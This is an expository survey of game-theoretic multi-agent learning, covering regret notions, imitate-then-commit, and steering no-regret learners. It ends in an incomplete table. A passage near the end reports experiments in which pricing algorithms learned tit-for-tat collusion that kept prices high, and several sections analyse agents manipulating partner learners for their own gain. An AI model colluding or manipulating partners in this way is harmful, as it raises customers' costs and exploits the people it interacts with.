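Ties don't always occur. In the game by Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which the players prefer different actions, players using fictitious play can mismatch forever. The same happens to two agents whose conventions each name their own favourite action. They switch in the same round, and since $\sqrt2$ is irrational, neither ever finds the two actions equally good, so no coin toss ends the mismatch.

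Two agents that fall back on multiplicative weights can't fail this completely, because adversarial consistency, unlike stochastic consistency, guarantees each of them nearly its security value. In this game that value is 0.41 a round, with payoffs scaled so that the highest is 1.

### What changes from targeted learning

Loftin and colleagues object that Powers and Shoham's target classes generally exclude other adaptive agents, so an agent may settle for its security value when it meets another learner.

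Consistency against everyone rules out settling for the security value when a fixed action would have earned clearly more. Suppose a partner in the coordination game plays A in 80 per cent of the rounds, following some complicated rule outside every target class. The agent could get the security value of 0.5 by tossing a coin, but an adversarially consistent agent has to earn at least $0.8-\varepsilon$, because always playing A would have earned 0.8.

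Loftin and colleagues say a second difference is that their guarantees hold over a fixed number of rounds rather than in the long run. This overstates the contrast, since Powers and Shoham had already required learners to achieve the specified payoffs within a polynomial number of rounds.

Compatibility also applies to agents that aren't copies, which is a larger gain. Suppose one company's agent falls back on fictitious play and another's on multiplicative weights. If both use the same convention, and it doesn't involve chance, they never switch to their fallbacks when they play each other, so the difference doesn't affect their play. The handshake of Powers and colleagues also let different programs work together, but the programs had to share a protocol for recognising one another. Compatible agents only have to agree on which equilibrium to play when the payoffs are public.

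Consistency also makes an agent easier for outsiders to work with. In the example with opposite conventions, suppose the second agent had kept playing B. The first would have switched to B after 593 rounds and kept playing it, since it had seen nothing but B's. The pair would have wasted 593 rounds instead of 1,186. A partner with a grim trigger would never have switched. Loftin and colleagues suggest that a "universally cooperative" agent might use this to cooperate with consistent partners without agreeing on a convention first. Such an agent would have to know which action to keep playing, which is easy in the coordination game but harder when it doesn't know what its partner wants. It would also fail if its partner held out for a different action, because the two would never match.

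The price is that a consistent agent can't keep cooperating with tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma, as Manipulator does.

Agents in this model still need to share a convention. They must agree on an equilibrium for every game they might play, and on who is the row player if the two parts differ. If their types are private, they must also agree on a handshake. Being rational doesn't guarantee any of this agreement, so combining two socially intelligent classes doesn't generally produce another one. For example, if a game has ten equally good equilibria and two companies each choose one at random, their agents have a one in ten chance of being compatible from the start.

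Loftin and colleagues ask whether one agent could learn to cooperate with every socially intelligent agent. Under their definition, the second requirement doesn't help such an agent, because the members of a class can start with a secret sequence of moves and treat anyone who gets it wrong as an outsider, with whom they only have to be consistent. The agent would then have to cooperate with any consistent partner, which the researchers say is impossible in general. The agent therefore needs some information about the conventions of the population it will join.

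## Learning a population's conventions by watching it

Loftin and colleagues point out that members of any socially intelligent class can demand a password, a secret sequence of opening moves, from their partners, so a newcomer can't rely on social intelligence alone. In a game of $T$ rounds, a password of $k$ moves lowers each member's average payoff per round by at most $k/T$. For a password of 20 moves in a game of 10,000 rounds, that is at most 0.002. An outsider that picks between two actions at random has about one chance in a million of getting this password right.

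Failing the test isn't always serious, since the partner must still be consistent. In the coordination game, the outsider can keep playing A, and a partner using multiplicative weights will soon play A too. The password does serious harm when the outsider also needs to learn its partner's preferences and members reveal these only to one another.

But anyone who has watched two members meet can copy a fixed password. Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin therefore ask how well an agent can do if it first studies recordings of the population.

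### The learning problem

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues give the agent $K$ recorded episodes, each showing two random members of the population playing all $T$ rounds, with every move and both members' types included. The agent then meets a new member whose type it can't see. Because this partner is chosen at random, the agent can treat the whole population as one partner that randomises, however much the members differ.

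The agent's goal is to serve its partner. Let $u_2(a,b)$ be the partner's payoff when the agent plays $a$ and the partner plays $b$, and let $v_2$ be the partner's payoff in whichever Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium is worst for it. The agent's altruistic regret is

$$R^{\text{alt}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[v_2-u_2(a_t,b_t)\bigr].$$

The agent's own payoff doesn't appear in the formula.

In the paper's surgeon example, the hospital uses an AI system as the second surgeon, and one round is a complete operation. The table gives all the payoffs for an experienced surgeon (rows) and an inexperienced one (columns):

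| | Cautious | Balanced | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7, 7 | 4, 5 | 3, 3 |
| Balanced | 4, 5 | 6, 6 | 5, 4 |
| Fast | 3, 3 | 5, 4 | 4, 2 |

Suppose the AI system takes the experienced surgeon's role. Working cautiously together is the only Pareto-optimal equilibrium, so $v_2$ is 7. Working at a balanced pace together is also an equilibrium, and neither surgeon has any regret there. But the partner gets only 6, so the altruistic regret is 1 per operation.

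These payoffs don't support the paper's story, in which the experienced surgeon works fast because she misjudges her colleague. Her payoff is 1 higher at a balanced pace than at a fast one whatever her colleague does, so she has no reason to work fast with anyone. Getting stuck at the balanced pace is the more plausible failure.

### Consistent members that don't cooperate

Recordings are useless if the population's members are consistent but not compatible. For example, suppose each player's payoff in a game depends only on what the other does. The agent gets 3 if its partner plays A and 1 if its partner plays B. One type of partner gets 4 if the agent plays A and 2 if the agent plays B, while the other type gets 2 if the agent plays A and 4 if the agent plays B.

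No partner can have regret in this game, because its own moves never affect its payoff. Both types can therefore play B forever and still be consistent. If they do, the agent can't tell them apart, even from infinitely many recordings. It has to guess, and half the time its partner gets 2 a round instead of 4.

The example depends on the definition of dominance. Under the 2023 definition, an equilibrium that gives the agent 3 and the partner 2 would count as Pareto-optimal, because no other equilibrium gives the agent more than 3. The benchmark $v_2$ would fall to 2, and the altruistic regret would disappear. Under the 2025 definition, an equilibrium is also dominated if another gives one agent more and the other no less, so the benchmark stays at 4.

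Compatibility would make the recordings informative. Two members must learn each other's preferences to reach the best equilibrium of this game, so their early moves must reveal those preferences.

### Cooperative members that punish mistakes

If the members are compatible but not consistent, they can punish a single mistake for the rest of the game, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues construct such a class using a password that changes every time. Each player has $N$ actions. The first $N-1$ give a payoff of 1 and the last gives 0, whatever the other player does. For $k-1$ rounds, each member chooses randomly among the first $N-1$ actions, and these moves serve as a challenge. In round $k$, its partner must answer with the one action that the population's secret rule assigns to that challenge. If it doesn't, the member plays the zero-payoff action for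 the rest of the game.

Recordings give the agent the answers only to the challenges it has seen. For a new challenge, it has to guess. Whatever method it uses to learn, its expected altruistic regret is at least

$$\frac{T-k}{e}\cdot\frac{N-2}{N-1}\cdot\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{(N-1)^{k-1}-1}{2K+1}\right\}.$$

With three actions and a challenge of ten moves, there are 1,024 possible challenges. In a long game, the agent needs about 9,400 recordings before the bound falls to 0.01 a round. For a challenge of twenty moves, it needs about 9.6 million.

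Consistency rules out this punishment, since a member who plays the worthless action has a regret of 1 per round. But Bandyopadhyay and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for populations that satisfy both assumptions. They combine the changing password with a game like the earlier one, so that an agent that fails the test meets a partner who stays consistent without ever revealing its type.

Up to a constant factor, the expected altruistic regret is then at least

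$$(T-k)\min\left\{\frac12,\ \frac{N^{k-2}-1}{2K+1}\right\},$$

where the password can take up about $\varepsilon T$ rounds, because the definitions tolerate an average loss of $\varepsilon$. In a game of 10,000 rounds with $\varepsilon=0.01$, that allows 100 rounds. With two actions, the agent would need on the order of $10^{29}$ recordings. With no recordings at all, the minimum is one half, so the agent can't be sure of cooperating on first meeting.

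### Copy first, then commit

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues get a positive result by adding one more assumption: members already cooperate well with one another within the first $m$ rounds, where $m$ is much smaller than $T$. Their agent, which they call imitate-then-commit, works as follows:

1. For $m$ rounds, it copies the population. After each history it plays an action with the frequency with which members played it after the same history in the recordings. If it has never seen the history, it picks an action at random.
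2. It tabulates the opening. Let $z(a,b)$ be the share of these rounds in which the agent played $a$ and its partner played $b$.
3. It draws one of the partner's actions, $b$, with probability $z(b)=\sum_a z(a,b)$, the share of rounds in which the partner played it.
4. For the rest of the game, it plays the mixed strategy $x_b(a)=z(a,b)/z(b)$. This reproduces how often the agent itself played each action in the rounds when its partner played $b$.

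The agent has to copy to pass any test the partner sets during the opening. Failing a later test does little harm, because the partner still has to be consistent and the agent relies only on that consistency from then on.

Suppose the AI surgeon and an inexperienced partner have done ten operations together, with these counts:

| | Partner balanced | Partner cautious |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent balanced** | 1 | 2 |
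| **Agent cautious** | 1 | 6 |

The partner has averaged 6.3. With probability 0.8, the agent commits to working cautiously three-quarters of the time and at a balanced pace otherwise. The partner's best response is to work cautiously, which yields 6.5, the same as it averaged in the eight operations behind that mix. With probability 0.2, the agent commits to an even mix of the two paces. In the two operations behind that mix, the partner worked at a balanced pace and averaged 5.5, but a cautious pace would now yield 6. If the partner chooses its best response in both cases, it can expect 6.4.

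The same argument works in every game. The partner's average payoff in the opening is

$$\sum_{a,b}z(a,b)\,u_2(a,b)=\sum_b z(b)\sum_a x_b(a)\,u_2(a,b)\ \le\ \sum_b z(b)\max_{b'}\sum_a x_b(a)\,u_2(a,b').$$

The equality comes from grouping the rounds by what the partner did. The inequality holds because a partner facing $x_b$ can always keep playing $b$, and its best response does at least as well. The right-hand side is the payoff the partner can expect after the agent commits.

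Drawing $b$ first keeps the two players' moves coordinated. Suppose the players alternated between matching on A and matching on B at the start of the coordination game. An agent that reproduced its own overall frequencies would choose A or B with equal probability every round, and its partner could earn only 0.5. An agent that draws $b$ first commits to either A or B, so its partner can earn 1.

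Bandyopadhyay and colleagues explain the opening as a way to learn the partner's private type, but the algorithm is simpler than that. The agent needs only the table of joint play, and it never works out the type or uses the partner's payoffs. It also repeats whatever went wrong in the opening. Always working cautiously would have given the partner 7, but the agent has no way to detect this.

### The guarantee

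Suppose the population is $(\delta_0,\varepsilon_0,T)$-consistent and $(\delta_1,\varepsilon_1,m)$-compatible. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues state that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R^{\text{alt}}}{T}\right]\le\delta(K)+\varepsilon_1+\delta_1+\frac{T-m}{T}(\varepsilon_0+\delta_0),$$

$$\delta(K)=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{N^{2(m+1)}\,m\ln K}{K}\right\}.$$

The term $\delta(K)$ bounds how far the copied opening can differ from a real one. The next two terms allow for members who don't cooperate perfectly in the opening, and the last allows for a partner who doesn't find its best response once the agent has committed.

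For a game of 10,000 rounds with two actions, the consistent agents from the previous section have $\varepsilon_0=0.045$ with $\delta_0=0.05$. If $\varepsilon_1$ and $\delta_1$ are also 0.05 and $\delta(K)$ is 0.1, the bound is about 0.3 a round on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee is modest, because two agents that choose actions by tossing coins in the coordination game fall only 0.5 short.

The bound also leaves out a small loss. It assumes the partner is consistent within the committed rounds, but the definition requires consistency only over the whole game. Suppose two players alternate successfully between A and B for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds, and the agent then commits to A. The partner has earned 100 so far, whereas either fixed action would have earned 50. It can now play B for 50 rounds, earning nothing, and still finish with zero regret. Its altruistic loss is 0.05 a round,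 although every term in the published bound could be close to zero in a longer game with the same proportions. Replacing the last term with $\varepsilon_0+\delta_0+m/T$ corrects the bound. The correction is negligible if the opening is a tiny part of the game.

### How many recordings it takes

The number of recordings grows exponentially with the length of the opening. To bring $\delta(K)$ down to 0.1, the formula requires:

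| Actions | Imitated rounds | Recordings, about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1,100 |
| 2 | 3 | 87,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 10 | 9.6 billion |
| 3 | 5 | 530 million |

In the hospital, with only two speeds to choose from, 3.1 million recordings would mean observing 3.1 million different pairs of surgeons, each through their first five operations together. The agent doesn't need to see later operations. Learning to copy a whole game would take far more recordings, because the exponent would depend on $T$ rather than $m$. For a game of 100 rounds, the factor $N^{2(m+1)}$ would become $2^{202}$.

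These figures show how the requirement grows, but they aren't exact. The formula comes from *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which proves its bounds only up to an unspecified constant. The table uses 1 for that constant.

The published formula also overcounts histories. With two actions, an agent that makes five choices can face only 341 different histories when choosing, but the formula uses $N^{2(m+1)}$, which is 4,096. Using 341 instead reduces the requirement from 3.1 million to about 210,000.

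The 2025 paper refers readers to the 2024 version by Loftin and colleagues for its supplementary material, but that version has an older, weaker bound. The older $\delta(K)$ has $m^2$ in place of $m$ and an extra factor for the number of types. With two types and five imitated rounds, the older bound requires about 36 million recordings instead of 3.1 million. The newer form is justified because Rajaraman and colleagues show that the chance of reaching an unfamiliar state grows only linearly with the episode's length.

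The extra factor for types disappears because the newer agent copies the average behaviour of members of all types, so it effectively acts like a randomly chosen member. That suits an assistant without preferences of its own, but an agent that has to act as a particular type would still need separate recordings of that type.

A better way of copying can't remove the exponential growth in general. Rajaraman and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a logarithmic factor, and it holds even if the learner can ask the expert what to do in each state it visits. In their worst case, one wrong action leads to a state where the learner can earn no more reward, and the learner can't avoid that action because it has no information about states it has never seen.

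Real populations may be much easier to copy. If a population has eight types of member and each type follows fixed rules, only 64 openings occur, one for each pair of types, however long the opening is. If all pairs are equally common, an agent that has studied 300 recordings will meet an unfamiliar opening less than 1 per cent of the time.

Keeping the opening short is harder, because the members have to average a good payoff over just those $m$ rounds, including any they spend identifying each other. Suppose they earn nothing during a three-round handshake and then cooperate perfectly. Their average shortfall is $3/m$, so the opening must last 30 rounds to bring it down to 0.1. For two actions and 30 rounds, the general formula requires about $7\times10^{22}$ recordings. A designer who knew when the handshake ended could leave those rounds out of the table and use a much shorter opening.

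### A partner with no say

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues write that the agent tries to "coerce" its partner into playing a strategy that keeps altruistic regret low. The word is accurate because the agent stops responding after round $m$, so the partner has to do all the adapting. The agent's strategy stays fixed even if the partner's needs change or the opening rounds were atypical.

The commitment can also turn a fair arrangement into an unfair one. In Chicken, two members might take turns daring and yielding, which gives each of them 2.5 on average. After such an opening, the agent in effect tosses a coin once to choose which action to commit to for the rest of the game. Its partner can then get only 1 a round if the agent chose Dare, or 4 if it chose Yield. The average is still 2.5, so the derivation holds, but no single partner gets that average. Altruistic regret doesn't measure this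 unfairness, because the partner's worst Pareto-optimal equilibrium in Chicken gives it only 1.

The guarantee also depends on how well people learn. If surgeons have as much regret as the bidders in Nisan and Noti's auctions, almost all of that regret enters the bound, and more recordings can't reduce it.

Nothing protects the agent's own payoff. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues expect that outcomes with low regret for the partner will usually be good for the agent too, but their own example shows that this can fail. In the game where each player's payoff depends only on the other's action, the agent can give its partner 4 every round and get 1 in return, because the partner gains nothing by choosing the action that would give the agent 3. A hospital may accept this from its assistant, but a company would not accept it from an agent that negotiates with customers.

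Work on exploiting learners shows how hard it would be to add such protection. An agent's Stackelberg value is the most it can earn by committing to a strategy when its partner plays a best response. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) proves that whatever algorithm an agent uses, if it doesn't know its partner's payoffs, some no-regret partner can keep it from getting close to this value. If the agent knows enough about how its partner learns, it can succeed by spending a small part of the game estimating the partner's payoffs and then steering the partner towards the outcome it wants.

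Even when the agent can find the best commitment, the search may take too long. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli found games in which the search takes a polynomial number of rounds against partners with no swap regret, but exponentially many against some partners with no external regret. Ananthakrishnan, Dagan and Yang proved that against fictitious play, the number of rounds can grow exponentially with the accuracy the agent wants. Imitate-then-commit avoids this long search because it starts from recordings and aims only to preserve the partner's payoff.

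The model covers only two players who face the same table of payoffs in every round and see each other's actions perfectly. It doesn't fit a surgical team, which has more than two members and treats patients who differ from one another.

### Conversational assistants

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* applies the theory to assistants based on language models. In its example, Alice leads a software team and spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate towards her colleagues. The assistant still sends curt messages under pressure, and it assigns work unfairly to people who have told it about their personal constraints. They stop mentioning these constraints, the assistant never asks about them, and Alice eventually gives up on it.

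The paper traces this failure to training on conversations between people. An assistant has to learn from long histories, but few examples of them exist. If it behaves slightly differently from a human colleague, people may also treat it in ways that never occur in its training data, for example by withholding information. The paper therefore argues that supervised fine-tuning, which aims for imitation throughout, may have the wrong objective. The assistant should imitate people only until it has learned enough about its user.

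This diagnosis is plausible, but imitate-then-commit is a poor remedy for Alice's problem. She gives up on the assistant because it ignores repeated corrections, and an agent that has committed to a mixed strategy ignores every correction. The theory would protect her only if she could get a good result by adapting to the assistant and were willing to do so.

The paper reports no experiments, and its bound is hard to apply to language. If each speaker could choose among only 1,000 messages, imitating two rounds would require about 400 million recorded conversations, even with the smaller count of histories and no separate allowance for types. The bound treats every history as unrelated to every other. Language models may need far fewer conversations because they don't, but the theorem gives no guarantee for what they infer from similar conversations.

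### Agents that keep adapting

More recent methods adjust to the partner throughout the interaction. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) clusters the partners seen in training and learns a response to each cluster. During play, a no-regret algorithm tracks which cluster best predicts the partner's actions, and it allows for a partner who switches strategy several times. Here the agent has low regret, whereas imitate-then-commit assumes that its partner does. The paper derives a bound under which the agent should do no worse with an unfamiliar partner than if it responded to the closest strategy from training.

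Other methods learn directly from recordings of people. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes one called MESH, which sorts recordings of pairs of people into clusters and learns a strategy from each cluster. It then combines these strategies according to how well each explains a new partner's recent actions.

Imitate-then-commit can also lock in a mediocre convention, because it preserves whatever convention the opening produced. *ConventionPlay* (2026) trains an agent to test whether its partner can follow a better convention and, if so, to steer the partner towards it. When some conventions gave higher rewards than others, this agent scored 10 to 50 per cent more than earlier methods with partners who could adapt. It scored up to 5 per cent less with partners who knew only one convention, because testing them lowered its score and brought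 no benefit. When all conventions gave the same reward, it did about as well as the earlier methods.

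## Cooperation that low regret rules out

A better convention can't help two socially intelligent agents cooperate in a long prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the stage game, so both agents can defect in every round and still meet every requirement of the model.

Compatibility isn't the obstacle, since two agents that always cooperate earn 3 each and it asks only for about 1. The obstacle is consistency. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, each round of cooperation adds a quarter of a point to an agent's regret, whatever its partner does. An agent whose regret stays below $\varepsilon$ a round can therefore cooperate in at most a share $4\varepsilon$ of the rounds. Using the $\varepsilon$ that Loftin and colleagues prove for their adversarially consistent agent, with two actions and $\delta=0.05$, the limits are:

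| Rounds | $\varepsilon$ | Largest share of rounds with cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.045 | 18% |
| 100,000 | 0.014 | 6% |

In games shorter than about 340 rounds, the limit on regret is so loose that even tit-for-tat meets it. The limit tightens as the game gets longer, although cooperation is worth most in long relationships. People often sustain cooperation in repeated dilemmas, which would be irrational under the model, even though they earn up to three times as much as agents that always defect.

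Requiring low regret restricts cooperation only when the best joint outcome isn't an equilibrium of the stage game. If both agents have the same payoffs, the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium. Low regret also allows agents to take turns in Chicken. Each agent averages 2.5 a round, while always daring against the other agent's same moves would have earned 2, so its regret is minus 0.5 a round.

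### Counting the partner's reaction

Policy regret avoids the problem because it accounts for the partner's reaction, but keeping policy regret low requires some limit on the partner's memory. Arora and colleagues (2012) assume that the agent's payoff in each round depends only on its current action and its previous $m$ actions. For tit-for-tat, $m$ is 1.

They then take an algorithm with low external regret and slow it down. The agent repeats each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds, with $\tau>m$, and reports only the batch's average payoff to the algorithm. After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the partner is reacting only to the current action. If the original algorithm's regret over $J$ decisions is at most $R(J)$, then policy regret compared with the best fixed action is at most

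$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau .$$

Longer batches leave the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from, which increases the first term. Shorter batches increase the second term, because the partner is still reacting to an old action in a larger share of the rounds.

Suppose the agent uses EXP3, a standard algorithm for agents that see only their own payoffs, and its partner plays tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma. Over 10,000 rounds, the best batch length is about 16, and the bound guarantees an average payoff of about 2.25, compared with about 1 for always defecting. Over a million rounds, the best length is about 74, and the guarantee rises to 2.84.

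An agent that learns this way gives up low external regret. The 2018 paper by Arora and colleagues has a small game that shows how much the two measures can conflict. Call the agent's actions Give and Take, and the partner's Open and Closed. The table shows the agent's payoffs:

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 0.75 | 0 |
| Take | 1 | 0 |

The partner gets 1 whatever happens. It plays Open if the agent gave in the previous round and Closed if the agent took. An agent that always gives earns 0.75 a round, but has an external regret of 0.25 a round because Take would have earned 1 against the same moves. To remove that regret, the agent must almost never give twice in a row. The best it can then do is alternate between Give and Take, which earns an average of 0.5 a round.

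The same paper defines a policy equilibrium to describe how agents with low policy regret eventually play. Each player follows a rule that chooses its action from the partner's last few moves, and the rules may be random and correlated. The rules form a policy equilibrium if neither player would earn more by switching permanently to one fixed action, given how the partner would react. Two tit-for-tat players who cooperate are in a policy equilibrium, because each earns 3 and would earn only 1 by always defecting.

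Low policy regret allows cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but doesn't require it. Two agents that always defect also have no policy regret, since neither would respond if the other began to cooperate. More generally, Arora and colleagues prove that every coarse correlated equilibrium is also the outcome of some policy equilibrium.

The 2018 definition also leaves out what the agent could gain by influencing its partner over many rounds. It compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had changed its last $m$ moves and the earlier history had stayed the same. A partner using multiplicative weights hardly reacts to a few recent moves, but it may react strongly to a change that lasts for hundreds of rounds.

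Liu and colleagues use a broader comparison, which they call repeated policy regret. The alternatives include strategies that respond to the partner and change over time, so two tit-for-tat players have low regret. To make low regret possible, Liu and colleagues have to limit how much the partner and the alternative strategies remember, and how much the alternatives change during the game.

Minimising this regret is also computationally harder, because the agent's present choices affect the rewards from its later ones. One of the three proposed algorithms assumes access to a solver for difficult optimisation problems, another minimises a simpler approximation, and the third needs partners that change their strategies slowly. In experiments, minimising the new regret led to more cooperation in games such as Stag Hunt, where two hunters do best by hunting a stag together but each is safer hunting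 alone. Stag Hunt is an easier case than the prisoner's dilemma, because hunting the stag together is already an equilibrium in a single round of the game.

### Agreeing on an equilibrium of the repeated game

A designer could instead define compatibility in terms of an equilibrium of the repeated game rather than the stage game. This allows a great deal of cooperation, by a family of results in game theory called the folk theorem. If the game has no known last round and the agents care enough about the future, they can achieve in equilibrium any pair of average payoffs that they can produce together and that gives each more than its security value. They follow an agreed sequence of moves, and if one agent departs from it, the other holds that agent to its security value.

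The difficulty is that there are so many equilibria. Two agents who repeat a ten-round cycle in the prisoner's dilemma can reach 70 pairs of average payoffs that are better for both than mutual defection. Of these, 13 are Pareto-efficient, ranging from 3 each to 3.6 for one agent and 1.2 for the other. Equal payoffs are an obvious choice in a symmetric game, but most real interactions aren't symmetric, and the agents may not know each other's payoffs.

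Agents that choose different equilibria can do worse than agents with different conventions in the coordination game. If one agent expects constant cooperation and the other plans to defect every fifth round, the first will treat that defection as a betrayal. If both use grim triggers, they will then defect forever.

Agents also have to agree on the punishment. One round is enough in this dilemma, since defecting once and then accepting the punishment earns 4 and then 0, less than the 3 and 3 from cooperating twice. If a lone defector got 7, one round would not be enough. Powers and Shoham had to build in the condition that one round is enough for the part of Manipulator that proposes cooperation, because it remembers only one round. Short punishments can also go wrong when agents make mistakes. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 2 each.

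Loftin and colleagues' games have a fixed length that both agents know, so cooperation in the dilemma can only be an approximate equilibrium.

### Equilibria between learning algorithms

Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz proposed efficient learning equilibrium in the early 2000s for agents that don't know a game's payoffs at the start. Each agent's strategic decision is which learning algorithm to use. Two algorithms are in such an equilibrium if they meet two conditions within a number of rounds polynomial in the size of the game and the required accuracy. When both agents use these algorithms, each must earn about as much as in a Nash equilibrium between agents that knew the game from the start. An agent that switches to another algorithm must gain no more than a small amount.

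If the agents can see each other's actions and payoffs, they can achieve this by trying every combination of actions, computing an agreed equilibrium of the repeated game, and punishing any departure from it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that equilibrium can be mutual cooperation. But the definition covers only cases where one agent departs from a particular pair of algorithms. If two companies choose algorithms from different pairs, each agent departs from the other's plan, and the agents may punish each other.

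The second condition is still a useful test for any learner a company might deploy. A learner passes if its partner's designer could not gain by replacing the partner with something else. Two agents with low external regret can fail this test badly.

### Steering a learner with low regret

Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, studied what payoff an agent can get if it knows that its partner has low external regret. They compare this payoff with the Stackelberg value, which is what the agent would get from the best strategy it could commit to. They prove that the agent can get arbitrarily close to this value in a long game against any such learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is redundant. The agent only has to keep playing a mixed strategy close to the best commitment until the learner adapts.

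The Stackelberg value can be much higher than the payoff in equilibrium. Take the teaching game that Shoham and colleagues used:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

If the row agent teaches the learner to play Right by always playing Up, the learner benefits too, getting 2 instead of its equilibrium payoff of 1. But the row agent can do better by playing Down slightly less than two-thirds of the time. Right is still the learner's best response, and the row agent averages almost 3.67. The learner then gets only about 0.67, less than in the equilibrium, but still has no regret.

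When the learner has only two actions, the row agent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run. With three, it sometimes can. Deng and colleagues show this with the following game, in which the learner chooses the column. The learner's payoff of 0.1 stands for any small positive number:

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

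The row agent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner plays Mid and the row agent loses 2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, it can't average more than 0 in any column. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

Now let the learner use fictitious play for 1,000 rounds. The row agent plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. Apart from ties, play goes like this:

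| Rounds | Row agent | Learner | Row agent's payoff per round | Learner's payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0 | 0.1 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |

By round 500, Left's running total is 50, Right's is 0 and Mid's is −500. Left loses its lead within 50 rounds of the switch, but Mid takes all 500 remaining rounds to catch up with Right. The row agent earns about 900 in the meantime. The learner earns about 0 and has no external regret, because always playing Mid or always playing Right would also have earned 0.

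The same plan works against any mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well behind another's. Multiplicative weights and the usual versions of EXP3 are mean-based. If both agents used multiplicative weights in this game, the learner would end up playing Mid and the row agent would get −2 a round. The row agent's designer could gain almost 3 a round by switching to the two-phase plan, so the two learners are not in an efficient learning equilibrium.

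### What low swap regret protects

The learner's mistake was to judge Mid by rounds in which it had been playing Left. Swap regret detects this by looking separately at the rounds in which the agent used each action. For rules $\phi$ that replace each action with another or leave it unchanged, the formula is:

$$R^{\text{swap}}=\max_{\phi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[u(\phi(a_t),b_t)-u(a_t,b_t)\bigr].$$

In the example, replacing Right with Mid would have earned the learner an extra 450, so its swap regret is 0.45 a round. As Hartline explains, a learner with low swap regret starts collecting new evidence when it moves to Right. It soon finds that Mid does better in those rounds and switches to it, so the plan fails.

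Deng and colleagues prove that a partner can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner with no swap regret. If the rounds are grouped by the learner's action, that action is close to a best response to the partner's mix of moves in each group. The partner therefore can't earn much more than the Stackelberg value in any group, or in the whole game. When the learner has only two actions, low external regret implies low swap regret, so a partner can exceed the Stackelberg value against a learner with low external regret only if the learner has at least three actions.

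*Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) states the converse, that a learner with low external regret must also have low swap regret if it can't be steered in this way. It also reports that no other algorithm does better than such a learner in the long run against every possible partner, and that some classic low-regret algorithms don't meet this standard.

The protection doesn't prevent bullying, because a partner can still commit to a strategy that is bad for the learner. In Chicken, a partner that always dares leaves the learner with a payoff of 1 a round, however low the learner's swap regret is. In the teaching game, the learner still gets about 0.67.

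Protection can also take a long time to appear when the learner has little at stake. Hartline gives a game in which the partner gains 1 whenever the learner makes a mistake that slightly lowers the learner's own payoff. If each mistake lowers that payoff by 0.05, a learner with a swap regret of 0.02 a round may make the mistake in 40 per cent of rounds. The partner then gains an average of 0.4 a round, although its Stackelberg value is 0. Hartline also notes that games with private types require a stronger condition than low swap regret, which matters for agents that have to learn each other's preferences.

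*Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (2024) points out that in some games both the learner and its partner do better when the learner uses an algorithm that the partner can manipulate, so preventing manipulation isn't always desirable.

With several learners, low swap regret may not be enough to prevent manipulation. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) considers sellers whose pricing algorithms all face the owner of an online marketplace. Even if each seller has low swap regret, the owner may gain by changing its strategy over time. The sellers choose independently in each round, but their actions can become correlated over many rounds. For example, two sellers may both choose one action in even rounds and another in odd rounds.

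Collina and colleagues construct algorithms that protect the sellers jointly without shared randomness. In each round, the algorithms compute a Nash equilibrium of a game among the sellers. Computing one is slow in general, and they prove that no efficient method can provide the same protection in every game unless Nash equilibria are easy to compute. The sellers must also all use the prescribed algorithms. If one doesn't, an extended version still gives each of the others low swap regret, but not joint protection.

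The difficulty of planning might also offer some protection. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* proves that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan against a known mean-based learner, even if the planner may use mixed strategies. But the proof concerns only nearly optimal plans, and it uses games whose number of actions grows with their length. The two-phase plan above took only simple arithmetic to find. Planning is also easy in purely competitive games, though low external regret already limits what the partner can gain in them.

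### Which requirement suits which game

Low regret is useful when the cooperation it rules out would harm someone else. Two sellers that keep prices high are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers pay more as a result. Hartline describes experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which learning algorithms with a one-round memory discovered a tit-for-tat pattern that kept prices high. Nobody had programmed them to collude, so inspecting the code would not reveal any intention to do so. Hartline and colleagues therefore propose that regulators define competitive behaviour as low swap regret. This rule would prohibit the same kind of conditional cooperation that a designer wants from, say, two delivery robots that take turns helping each other.

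The choice of requirement depends on the game and on what the partner can do:

| Situation | Suitable requirement | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals | Low external regret and compatibility | Agreeing on a convention |
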